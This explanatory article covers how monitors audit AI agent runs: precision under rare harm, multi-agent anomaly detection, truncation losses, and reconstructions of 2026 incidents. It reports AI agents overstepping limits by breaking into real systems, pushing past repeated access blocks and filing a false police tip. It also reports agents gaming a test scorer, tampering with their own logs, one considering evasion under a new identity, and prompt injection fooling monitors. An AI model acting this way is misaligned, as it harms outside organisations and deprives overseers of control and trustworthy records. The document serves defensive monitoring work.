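BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean traces it approves. *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub> are the probabilities of each possible trace when there is no leak and when there is one. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much they differ. It is 0 if leaks and clean runs produce the same mix of traces, and 1 if no trace could come from both. When TV is 0, the best possible balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

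The nine models scored about 50% when TV was 0, which was the best possible score. When TV was 1, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program got every one of these cases right, but the models averaged 60.9%. In a further comparison, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

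To detect leaks that look plausible, the models needed both a reference and a rule for using it. They scored 50.4% when asked to imagine how the run would have gone with different data for the other customer, and 68.2% when given the user's true stored value without a comparison rule. All six models that Xu tested with both the value and the rule scored 100%. Where no stored value was available, actually repeating the request with different data for the other customer and giving the models the same rule produced a score of 90.0%.

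The strongest models in these tests included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may make better use of the evidence they have, but they can't exceed the limit. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude in their survey that detailed logs don't necessarily contain enough evidence and that an analysis needs criteria for judging them.

For an account recovery assistant, ordinary code can compare the new address with the registered one and pass the result to the auditor. This leaves the auditor to handle questions that code can't answer.

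### Anomalies between agents

Suppose the office agent reads the stranger's message and tells a second agent, "Dana at Northfield needs the current prices". The second agent's job is to send files to partners, so it sends the prices. An auditor that read only the second agent's run would see it doing its job. To find the problem, the auditor would have to trace the request back through the handoff to the stranger, who had no authority to make it.

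*SentinelAgent* (2025) describes failures in which no single agent is at fault. Detecting them requires reconstructing how messages and decisions across the whole system depended on one another.

Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *MAStitch*, use two kinds of auditor for this. Their system first divides the log into one piece for each time an agent runs. A local analyser compares each piece with that agent's configured role, goal, tools and task, so the system needs no history of normal runs. It writes a summary and a list of problems, and gives a score from 0 to 100, where a high score means a serious departure. A global analyser then reads these results in order and estimates, again from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the whole system is compromised. The system raises an alert if a local score reaches 70 or the global estimate reaches 75. (Elsewhere the paper gives 75 for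 the local threshold.)

The tests below used 200 logs for each threat, half of them anomalous. The single judge is one language model with a prompt written for the task. Both methods used GPT-4.1 mini.

| Threat | Single judge: caught | Single judge: false alarms | MAStitch: caught | MAStitch: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected misinformation | 92% | 10% | 71% | 1% |
| Injected instructions that disrupt later processing | 14% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
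| Hidden trigger in an agent | 36% | 11% | 86% | 1% |
| Instructions planted in web content | 69% | 20% | 99% | 6% |
| Insecure code | 29% | 3% | 87% | 31% |
| Poisoned documents in a database | 99% | 6% | 96% | 8% |

MAStitch caught 88% of the anomalous logs on average, compared with 57% for the single judge, but used about 13 times as many tokens. The single judge did slightly better on poisoned documents and caught more of the misinformation, so the extra analysis isn't always worthwhile.

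It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from looking across agents. Vaknin and colleagues tested versions without the configuration and without the analysers' internet search tool, and both did worse. Without the configuration, the share of anomalies caught fell from 88% to 78%. They don't report results for a version without the global analyser, which is meant to find problems between agents. Most of the attacks also began with harmful input to a particular agent, so they don't directly test failures where every agent does its job.

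Zhang and colleagues also tested their monitor on two simulated groups of agents. In one, an outside attacker tried to persuade a public-facing agent to obtain a secret key. The other simulated the attempt, described earlier, to destroy a data store. The gated auditor caught all ten attack runs in each simulation at the harmful action, with no false alarms on ten harmless runs. It used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than full auditing, respectively. But the harmless runs contained no legitimate sensitive operations, and the attackers sometimes revealed their intent in their cover stories.

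A harder test would require a detector to find the anomalous action in a long trace. *MAADBench* (2026) provides labels for this on 17,180 individual actions from multi-agent systems, about a fifth of them anomalous.

### What shortening a trajectory can lose

A long run can contain more text than an auditor can read at a reasonable cost, or at all. The software therefore has to leave out some of the text before anyone knows which records matter.

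Zhang and colleagues' auditor always receives the task but only a fixed number of recent records. Suppose that number is 50 and the manager has asked the office agent to "deal with this week's mail". The agent reads the stranger's message at record 12 and tries to share the price file at record 80. The auditor receives nothing from before record 30, so it doesn't see the message, and sharing a file is a plausible part of dealing with mail. The agent's later reasoning may still mention that Dana needs the prices, but without the message this looks like an established fact.

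Truncating long entries carries a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues keep the agent's own text and messages from other agents in full, but truncate ordinary tool output such as web pages. This saves a lot of space, but an attacker would plant an instruction in a web page, and truncation could remove it. Vaknin and colleagues acknowledge that MAStitch may also lose the details of an anomaly when it has to truncate a very long log. MAStitch's global analyser also relies on the local analysers' results. If a local summary reads "received a request for prices" and omits the sender, the global analyser can't detect that the request came from outside.

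*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence that are hard to keep. Sparse evidence is one relevant record among hundreds of routine ones. Delayed evidence is an early cue that matters only much later. Compositional evidence is a set of steps that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A running summary handles all three badly because its writer has to decide what to keep before knowing how the run will end.

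TRACE avoids this by reading the whole trajectory before compressing it. One model, the compressor, is trained to turn the trajectory into 16 vectors (lists of numbers) that capture signs of risk. A second model, the reader, takes these vectors and the full original trajectory and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. The vectors seem to help the reader focus on the risky parts, while the original text preserves the details.

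Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with MAGE, which updates a fixed-size memory as a run proceeds. On LongSafety, a benchmark of long conversations, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55% as the context grew, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. TRACE was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on R-Judge, which has shorter records, but up to 13 and 15 points more accurate on the other two benchmarks. These results are consistent with TRACE's advantage coming from keeping scattered evidence.

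TRACE doesn't reduce the computation needed for auditing, because the reader still has to process the whole trajectory. It also requires access to a model's internal workings, so an operator who rents an auditor through a web service couldn't use it.

Monitors may benefit more from tracking connections between actions than from seeing more history. Xu cites a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland of gradual attacks, which are spread over several code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes detected these attacks substantially better than monitors that only read more of the history. When used in a group of monitors, it reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

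An operator can apply the same idea to choosing records. Besides the latest records, the software can retrieve any earlier record that mentions the recipient, file or account in the pending action, and any record of a refusal or an instruction to stop. In the example with 50 records, a search for "Dana Reyes" would have retrieved the stranger's message in record 12.

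## Measuring missed cases and false alarms when harm is rare

The tuned monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested flagged 59 of 81 unsafe runs and 4 of 68 safe ones, so 94% of its flags were correct. That percentage would almost certainly be much lower in ordinary use, because very few runs there are unsafe, compared with more than half in the test.

### The same monitor on 100,000 runs

Suppose that an agent completes 100,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. One in a thousand is an assumption, and for many agents it is probably too high. If the monitor keeps the true-positive rate of 72.8% and the false-positive rate of 5.9% that it had in the test, the results are:

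| | Test set | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 81 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 68 | 99,900 |
| Harmful runs flagged | 59 | about 73 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 4 | about 5,900 |
| Precision | 94% | about 1.2% |

The monitor performs equally well in both columns. Only the mix of runs has changed, but reviewers would now have to open about 82 alerts for each harmful run they found.

Even catching all 100 harmful runs would raise the monitor's precision only to 1.7%, because nearly all the alerts come from harmless runs. For half of the alerts to be correct, the monitor could raise only 73 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless runs, to match its 73 true ones. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.07%, roughly an eightieth of the monitor's rate in the test.

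The general relationship is simplest in odds. If π is the share of runs that are harmful, then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For this monitor, the right-hand side is 1/999 × 12.3, or about 0.012. A flag is useful evidence because it multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by 12.3, but those odds start at 1 to 999, so a flagged run is still probably harmless.

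The same error rates could be good enough for a group of runs in which harm is more common. Suppose one in 20 account changes made without proof of ownership is a theft. If the monitor had the same error rates on those changes, its precision would be about 39%. This is a good reason to use a rule to pick out risky actions before an auditor judges them.

The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a run is harmless. About 99.97% of the unflagged runs would be harmless, compared with 99.9% of all runs. The unflagged runs would still include 27 harmful ones.

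### The argument's origin in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines this problem in programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base rate is how common something is before any test, and the fallacy is to ignore it. The paper's first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

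Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions (two a day, with ten records each). Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no measurements to support this opinion, and his base rates were also assumptions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the operator's dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

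A vendor's false-positive rate means little without its unit. Axelsson's rate is per audit record, while the 0.07% above is per run. An auditor that checks eight actions in each run and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will wrongly flag about 7.7% of harmless runs, if its errors are independent. To keep the rate per run at 0.07%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

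### What Snowflake's detector flagged

Snowflake has published figures from using its detector, described in earlier sections, on its own staff's agents. The figures appear in two undated versions of a post. In one version, Snowflake describes a review of 610 sessions that the detector flagged in a fixed snapshot of internal data.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
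| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore at least 3.4%, and would be 8.0% if every unresolved session were a true detection. The legitimate work included defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, which involve many of the same steps as an attack. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing the context. Some of the 21 confirmed cases were blocked attempts, so fewer than 21 sessions had harmful effects.

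The review covers only flagged sessions, so the number of harmful sessions the detector missed is unknown. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because Snowflake doesn't report how many harmless sessions the detector left unflagged. Snowflake assessed its own detector while preparing to offer it to customers, but it did publish an unflattering figure and warn that the figure did not measure accuracy in production.

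The other version omits this review. Snowflake instead reports the trials with security testers and engineering staff described earlier. It also says the detector now processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. At a false-positive rate of 5.9%, it would flag more than 1,000 a day.

The version with the 610 sessions is probably the earlier one, because it describes work before the detector went into production, while the other describes a detector already in production. The two are consistent if Snowflake changed the detector in between. According to the apparently earlier version, the review led the company to give the detector information about ownership, authorisation and requested scope before it escalates a case. The other version describes a second stage that uses authorisation scopes and people's roles. The 610 flags may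 therefore come from a detector with less context.

The 3.4% precision figure can't be compared directly with the result of the later trial, in which one of the three flagged engineers was a confirmed case. The 3.4% is based on sessions and the later result on people, and three people are too few to support any percentage. The detector's scope also changed. The apparently earlier version focuses on cyber misuse by users, while the other also covers agents that exceed their task, biological threats and breaches of company policy.

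A flag rate below 0.2% limits the false-positive rate. Even if every flag was wrong, the detector wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of harmless trajectories. But a low flag rate is not evidence of good detection, because a detector that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero. The same caution applies to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a third party's notes on a talk by Salesforce security staff. According to the notes, a detector reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day on the company's agent platform to fewer than 30 alerts. The notes call this a signal-to-noise ratio of 60,000 to 1, but it is the ratio of prompts to alerts, which would be the same if every alert were false.

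Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse measure. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a program that labels every run harmless is 99.9% accurate. The apparently earlier Snowflake post gives 98.2% accuracy with fast models, without a breakdown.

### Why test scores don't carry over

If one run in a thousand were harmful, a test set with 81 harmful runs would need about 81,000 runs in total, so test designers commonly use nearly equal numbers of harmful and safe runs. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, lists 80 safe and 68 unsafe multi-agent traces for the failure "acting without adequate approval". This balance inflates precision and any score that includes precision, but it doesn't distort the true-positive and false-positive rates. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent trajectories, states that it evaluates guard models on completed runs and does not measure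 how often agents behave unsafely in deployment.

Some datasets contain almost no error-free runs. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces of agents searching for information or fixing software, and found errors in 144 of them. They added constraints to the software tasks, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. This suits their purpose of testing whether models can locate and classify errors. But with four error-free traces, a false alarm on one of them would change the false-positive rate per trace by 25 percentage points. Nearly 42% of the 841 errors concern formatting or disregard for instructions, and the set has few examples of some rarer and more serious kinds, so a detector could do well overall and still miss most of the serious ones.

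Even a reasonable number of safe runs may be too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. If a detector raises four false alarms in 68 safe runs, the standard 95% interval for its true rate is about 2% to 14%, or roughly 2,300 to 14,200 false alarms in 100,000 runs. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.07%, a team would need about 4,100 safe runs without a false alarm.

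Zhang and colleagues kept only the OpenAgentSafety runs whose two labels agreed, which cover 145 of the benchmark's 356 tasks. An operator can't discard doubtful cases this way. Snowflake's reviewers could not settle 28 of their 610 sessions, and a test set limited to cases with matching labels would probably have left those out.

Zhang and colleagues also replayed recordings instead of running live agents, so they tested every monitor on identical behaviour. But a recorded agent can't react when a monitor blocks it, whereas a live one might stop or try another tool. The recordings came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and newer agents may make different mistakes or hide them better.

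Researchers can avoid the shortage of harmful runs by planting faults in clean ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, built their benchmark, TraceSafe-Bench, in this way:

1. They ran five models on tasks that require several tool calls and kept only the runs in which every call worked.
2. For each step, a program checked whether a particular fault would be plausible there.
3. Code then inserted the fault, sometimes with wording from a language model, and cut the trace off at that point.

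One such fault adds an access key to a call to a weather service that doesn't need one. The final set has 90 traces for each of 12 kinds of fault. Because the researchers inserted the faults, they knew where each one was and didn't need a person or a model to judge it.

Inserted faults may, however, be easier to recognise than natural ones. Several models found nearly all the faults that left visible marks in the data, such as an exposed key or a tool that doesn't exist. But Qwen3-14B, when asked to name the exact fault, identified fewer than 5% of cases where a tool's description contradicted its function. The traces also end where the fault occurs, whereas an auditor of a real run may have to find a fault with hundreds of steps after it. Chen and colleagues say they can't guarantee the original runs would be safe in every setting, so some of the "clean" traces may be mislabelled.

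Their results also show how much a true-positive rate can leave out. The table applies some of their rates to the same 100,000 runs. Llama Guard is trained specifically to detect unsafe content, and Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model.

| Model and question | Faulty traces flagged | Clean traces flagged | False alarms in 99,900 harmless runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, safe or unsafe | 19% | 2.5% | 2,500 | 0.8% |
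| Qwen3-14B, safe or unsafe | 82% | 86% | 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, clean or one of four kinds of risk | 83% | 16% | 16,000 | 0.5% |

With the simple question, Qwen3-14B flagged clean traces slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags were useless despite the high detection rate. Naming the kinds of risk helped a great deal, but its false-positive rate was still nearly 200 times the rate needed for half of its flags to be correct.

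### Testing a detector on its own traffic

A team that runs an agent can test its detector on the agent's real work. It first has to define a harmful run and decide who applies the definition. Reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell", because forcing a verdict would hide the cases where the trace lacks evidence. The team should also keep the detector's prompts, model and settings fixed during the test, as Snowflake did, or the results will combine different versions of the detector.

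The false-positive rate is fairly easy to estimate. The team can run the detector for a few weeks without letting it block anything, then divide flagged runs by all runs to get the flag rate. If harm is rare, nearly every flag is false, so the flag rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate. In the example with 100,000 runs, the flag rate would be 5.97% and the false-positive rate 5.9%. To estimate precision, reviewers label a random sample of the flags.

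Staff can estimate the true-positive rate by planting test cases. For example, they could ask a support assistant to attach a new email address to a test account they don't own, or send the office agent a message with a hidden instruction. They should use harmless test data but run the live agent, so that it can react if the detector blocks it. Each planted case needs a legitimate counterpart, such as a request from an owner who really has lost access to a mailbox. Otherwise, a detector that flags every request for a new address would get a perfect score.

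The people who tune the detector shouldn't see the planted cases beforehand, and the team should report results for each kind of misuse separately. A small sample again makes the estimate imprecise. If the detector catches 40 of 50 planted cases, its true detection rate for cases like these could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Planted cases also can't reveal kinds of misuse that nobody on the team thought of.

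### Looking for misses among unflagged runs

To find unexpected misses, reviewers have to read runs that the detector didn't flag. They should choose these runs at random and judge them without seeing the detector's result. A second reviewer should read some of the same runs, because frequent disagreement between reviewers means they aren't applying the same definition of harm.

A random sample from all the traffic is a slow way to find rare misses. In the example, about 94,000 runs are unflagged and 27 of those are harmful. A team that reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs would have only a 25% chance of seeing even one harmful run. If it found none, the usual rule of thumb would put the upper limit on the harmful share at 3 in 1,000, or about 280 missed runs. The detector caught 73 harmful runs, so its true-positive rate could be as low as 21%.

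Reading more runs soon becomes expensive. Annotators for Deshpande and colleagues took 30 to 40 minutes per trace and earned $12.66 for each. At that pace, 1,000 runs would take at least 500 hours. A reviewer with a narrower question might be quicker, since these annotators were marking every error in long traces.

It is better to sample more heavily where a miss would do the most damage. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged runs changed who could access an account. If reviewers read 500 of these at random and find no harm, the same rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 12 missed runs in the group. If they find two harmful runs, the estimate for the group is about eight, because each reviewed run represents four. The result applies only to account changes, so the team still needs a smaller sample from the other unflagged runs.

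Other models can help choose which traces people review. In the apparently later version of its post, Snowflake says that three reasoning models independently reviewed every trace, including those the detector had judged benign, and that people examined the cases where the models disagreed. Snowflake doesn't report how many missed cases this revealed. All three models may also make the same mistake, especially if the trace lacks the evidence they need, and people would then never see the case. Reviewers should therefore also check a few of the runs on which all the models agree.

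Complaints can also reveal missed cases. If an owner reports a stolen account, the team can check whether the detector flagged the run that changed it. Complaints don't give a miss rate, because some victims never notice the harm or never report it, but each confirmed complaint is a case the detector should have caught.

### Cost per alert and delay to detection

Each alert takes up a reviewer's time and inconveniences anyone whose honest request has to wait. The auditor also uses computing power on every run it checks. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing the tuned monitor's alerts from 100,000 runs would take about 1,000 hours, or 14 hours for each harmful run found.

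The same calculation can show whether a more sensitive detector is worth the extra review time and tokens. When Zhang and colleagues audited every action, the true-positive rate was 81.5% and the false-positive rate was 11.8%. On 100,000 runs, full auditing would catch about nine more harmful runs than the tuned monitor, but it would also raise about 5,900 more false alarms and use about 3.3 billion more tokens. Reviewers would spend about 113 hours for each additional harmful run caught. That might be reasonable for catching a large fraudulent payment, but probably not for catching a poorly worded draft.

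A detector's value also depends on when it raises a flag. For each planted case, the team should record when the harmful action happened, when the detector raised the flag and when a person first saw it. ATBench can't measure this timing because it labels whole trajectories rather than individual steps, so a flag counts as correct even if it comes after the harm.

Reporting the share of all cases flagged by certain times is more informative than reporting an average delay, which leaves out the cases the detector never flagged. Suppose a team stages ten account takeovers. The detector flags four before the change takes effect, three within the next ten minutes and one after six hours, and misses two. It has flagged 40% in time to prevent the change, 70% within ten minutes and 80% within a day. For a short Instagram username that a thief can sell within minutes, the first figure matters most.

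## Acting on an alert and reconstructing an incident

Even a timely flag prevents nothing unless a person or program responds to it. To choose a response, the reviewer must find out what the requester asked for, whether anyone with authority approved the action, who or what started it, and what it changed.

### Working through one alert

Suppose that the office agent has shared the price file with Dana Reyes, and a monitor flags the run a few minutes later. The reviewer might proceed like this:

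1. Read the original request. The manager wrote "Summarise my unread mail". The reviewer should also read her later messages, because she may have asked for the file afterwards. It is best to do this before reading the auditor's explanation, which could make an innocent request look suspicious.
2. Look for authority evidence in a system the agent doesn't control, such as the company's approval service. Here there is no approval. The reviewer should confirm that the service was working at that hour, since an outage would also leave no approval on record.
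3. Establish who started the action by following the trace back from the file share. Here it leads to a stranger's message. In other runs it might lead to another agent, a scheduled job or the agent's own plan.
4. Check the effect in the file service's records, not in the agent's report. The reviewer needs to know whether the link still works and whether Reyes has opened the file.

The answers point to different responses:

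| Findings | Response |
|---|---|
| The manager approved the share in a later message | Dismiss the alert and note which message settled it |
| Nobody approved it, and Reyes hasn't opened the file | Undo the share |
| Nobody approved it, and Reyes has opened the file | Undo the share and notify the purchasing team, which owns the file |
| The same stranger has written to other mailboxes that the agent handles | Suspend the agent and check those runs |
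| The evidence is missing or conflicting | Turn the share off for now and ask the manager directly |

The reviewer doesn't have to finish all four steps before acting. Turning off a share is easy to reverse, so it can come first. In a suspected account takeover, the reviewer could freeze the account's contact details before working out who the requester is. This would delay a real owner, but it might stop a thief from selling the account. The reviewer should then send any questions about the change to the address on file, not the one in the request.

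Reversing an action may not undo the harm it caused. Revoking a share doesn't delete a copy that Reyes has downloaded, and restoring an old email address doesn't sign out a thief who is logged in. Some actions can't be reversed, such as deleting another person's waitlist entry in the earlier example.

To suspend an agent, staff should withdraw its credentials or stop its process, because a message telling it to stop may arrive too late. They should first copy the trace to storage the agent can't reach. The US broadcaster KEYT reports that during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. After someone challenged its actions, the agent modified earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity.

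### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can hold an action until someone has checked it, or let it proceed and leave the check for later.

| | Block before the action | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Honest users wait for the check | Users don't wait, but harm can continue until someone finds it |
| Cost | The check has to run immediately on every covered action | The operator can check runs in batches or check only a sample |
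| Reversibility | Suits actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing private data | Suits actions that staff can undo, such as editing a draft |

A rough calculation can help an operator choose. Let *p* be the detector's precision, *D* the cost of holding up an honest request, and *L* the loss that would remain after a later review had found the harm and undone what it could. Blocking flagged actions costs less on average when

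$$\frac{L}{D} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At the 1.2% precision from the previous section, the remaining loss would have to be about 81 times the loss caused by a delay to justify blocking. At 39%, the precision for account changes made without proof of ownership, 1.5 times would be enough. The calculation assumes that later review finds every harmful action, so it somewhat understates the case for blocking.

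Delaying an action is a useful compromise. For example, a service could accept a new email address but wait a day before using it for password resets, and meanwhile send a warning to the old address.

Anthropic has tested both approaches on incidents involving its Claude models. In three sets of cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each exercise, the model had to find secret information on a fictional target's machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

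Anthropic ran the recordings of these incidents through several monitors, and the table compares two of them. The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, judges each action before it runs. The offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions like these.

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
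|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| An internal research model broke into a company's application | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and described it |

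The offline monitor did badly on the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. The monitor therefore treated the actions as having no real consequences. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. But in the research model's case, the reasoning exposed the harm. An operator could therefore apply the monitor to each run both with and without the agent's reasoning, and examine the run if either version flags it.

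A simpler explanation for auto mode's low rate for the research model may be that the run looked like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode had instructions not to block intended exercises.

Two other blocking systems did better, but neither result is strong evidence of how they would perform elsewhere. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would have stopped legitimate exercises too, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests. A newer monitor also caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had built it to detect models leaving their test environments.

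Blocking one action doesn't necessarily stop the agent. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic's live monitor now blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

Operators should be able to turn off blocking without turning off logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled both for traffic from outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Because the software had logged no flags, anyone looking for problem conversations had to search the raw transcripts.

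### How long discovery took in 2026

Several incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show how much time can pass before a later review begins.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach during an Anthropic test | January | August | By September |
| Three further breaches during Anthropic tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one organisation that Anthropic could not reach at first |
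| An OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 21 July | By 13 July |
| A false tip to Philadelphia police from an Anthropic agent | 18 July | Late September | Week of 5 October |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, cut off the attackers itself. Other targets limited the damage without identifying its source. PyPI's security software removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, and the police website marked the false tip as spam. The companies whose agents were responsible generally learned of these events later, from their own records.

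### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion eight days earlier but could not tell from its own logs why the agents had attacked. The evidence for that was in OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

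The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Their reasoning also showed that they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A log of commands would have shown the intrusion but not why the agents did it.

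The volume of material limited the review. METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, which was the main reason it used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI's first two sets of data were also incomplete, and the investigators returned twice to examine more.

Agents had tampered with the record of their tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. METR found only small tests of tampering, but its automated search missed several known cases, so it could not rule out larger falsifications. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their recorded reasoning, which helped METR work out what they were doing.

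METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. It also had no access to the main model involved, so it could not rerun that model to test its explanations. The agreed scope excluded agents' use of similar message boards during training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI set that scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR accepted the computing credits but took no payment. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. The findings still seem credible, particularly since many are unflattering to OpenAI, but they aren't a full account of the incident.

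### Anthropic's search through its transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July and found three breaches the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in storage for at least 12 weeks. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

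Detecting the problem took a day once someone looked. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time or reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have revealed it sooner.

The first search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find those in which Claude might have had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, and found a fourth breach, from January. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and the model later broke into a third party's system.

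Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The review found the same four breaches and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, but Claude may have missed similar cases, since another Claude-based monitor had accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real.

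To reconstruct the delays themselves, members of the US Congress sent Anthropic a letter asking it to publish the logs and state when each test began, when the model gained access and when the company learned of it (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). An operator needs the same three dates to work out how long its monitoring took to detect an incident.

The transcripts did not show conclusively why the models behaved as they did. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

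Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting models from saved points in the transcripts and changing the evidence available to them. For Mythos 5, stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, so Anthropic also tested whether permission mattered:

| Change to the transcript | How often Opus 4.7 acted on the real target |
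|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The results suggest that Opus 4.7 continued because it assumed it had permission, not because it doubted that the company was real. They are evidence of what the model tends to do from that point, but they can't prove what caused the original action. An investigator can run this kind of test only if the operator kept the full text the model had at each step and still has access to the same model.

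### A health portal and a police tip

The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* entry covers an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines. On 18 June, it reportedly continued past repeated access blocks into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Australian officials said the agent had opened public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

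The repeated blocks could have provided an early warning. A rule that flagged further attempts on a service after a block would have worked without the agent's reasoning or even its task. Knowing the task would have helped a reviewer afterwards, because research into public spending doesn't require writing files to somebody else's server.

No personal Medicare information is known to have been accessed, but this does not establish that the agent accessed none. To settle the question, an investigator would have to compare a complete record of the files opened on the portal with a complete record of the results the agent received.

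Anthropic disclosed a less technical group of incidents on 9 October. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the company found them by reviewing transcripts of its evaluations. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to perform example tasks on random web pages. It found a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and used the tip form to claim it had seen someone who matched the description. Agents also submitted 20 applications through a public visa form, as a State Department spokesman confirmed in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department didn't process the applications because they were all incomplete.

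The police had the false tip from the day Haiku submitted it, but their copy was little help in tracing its source. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Haiku left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic's transcript linked the tip's text to a model and a task.

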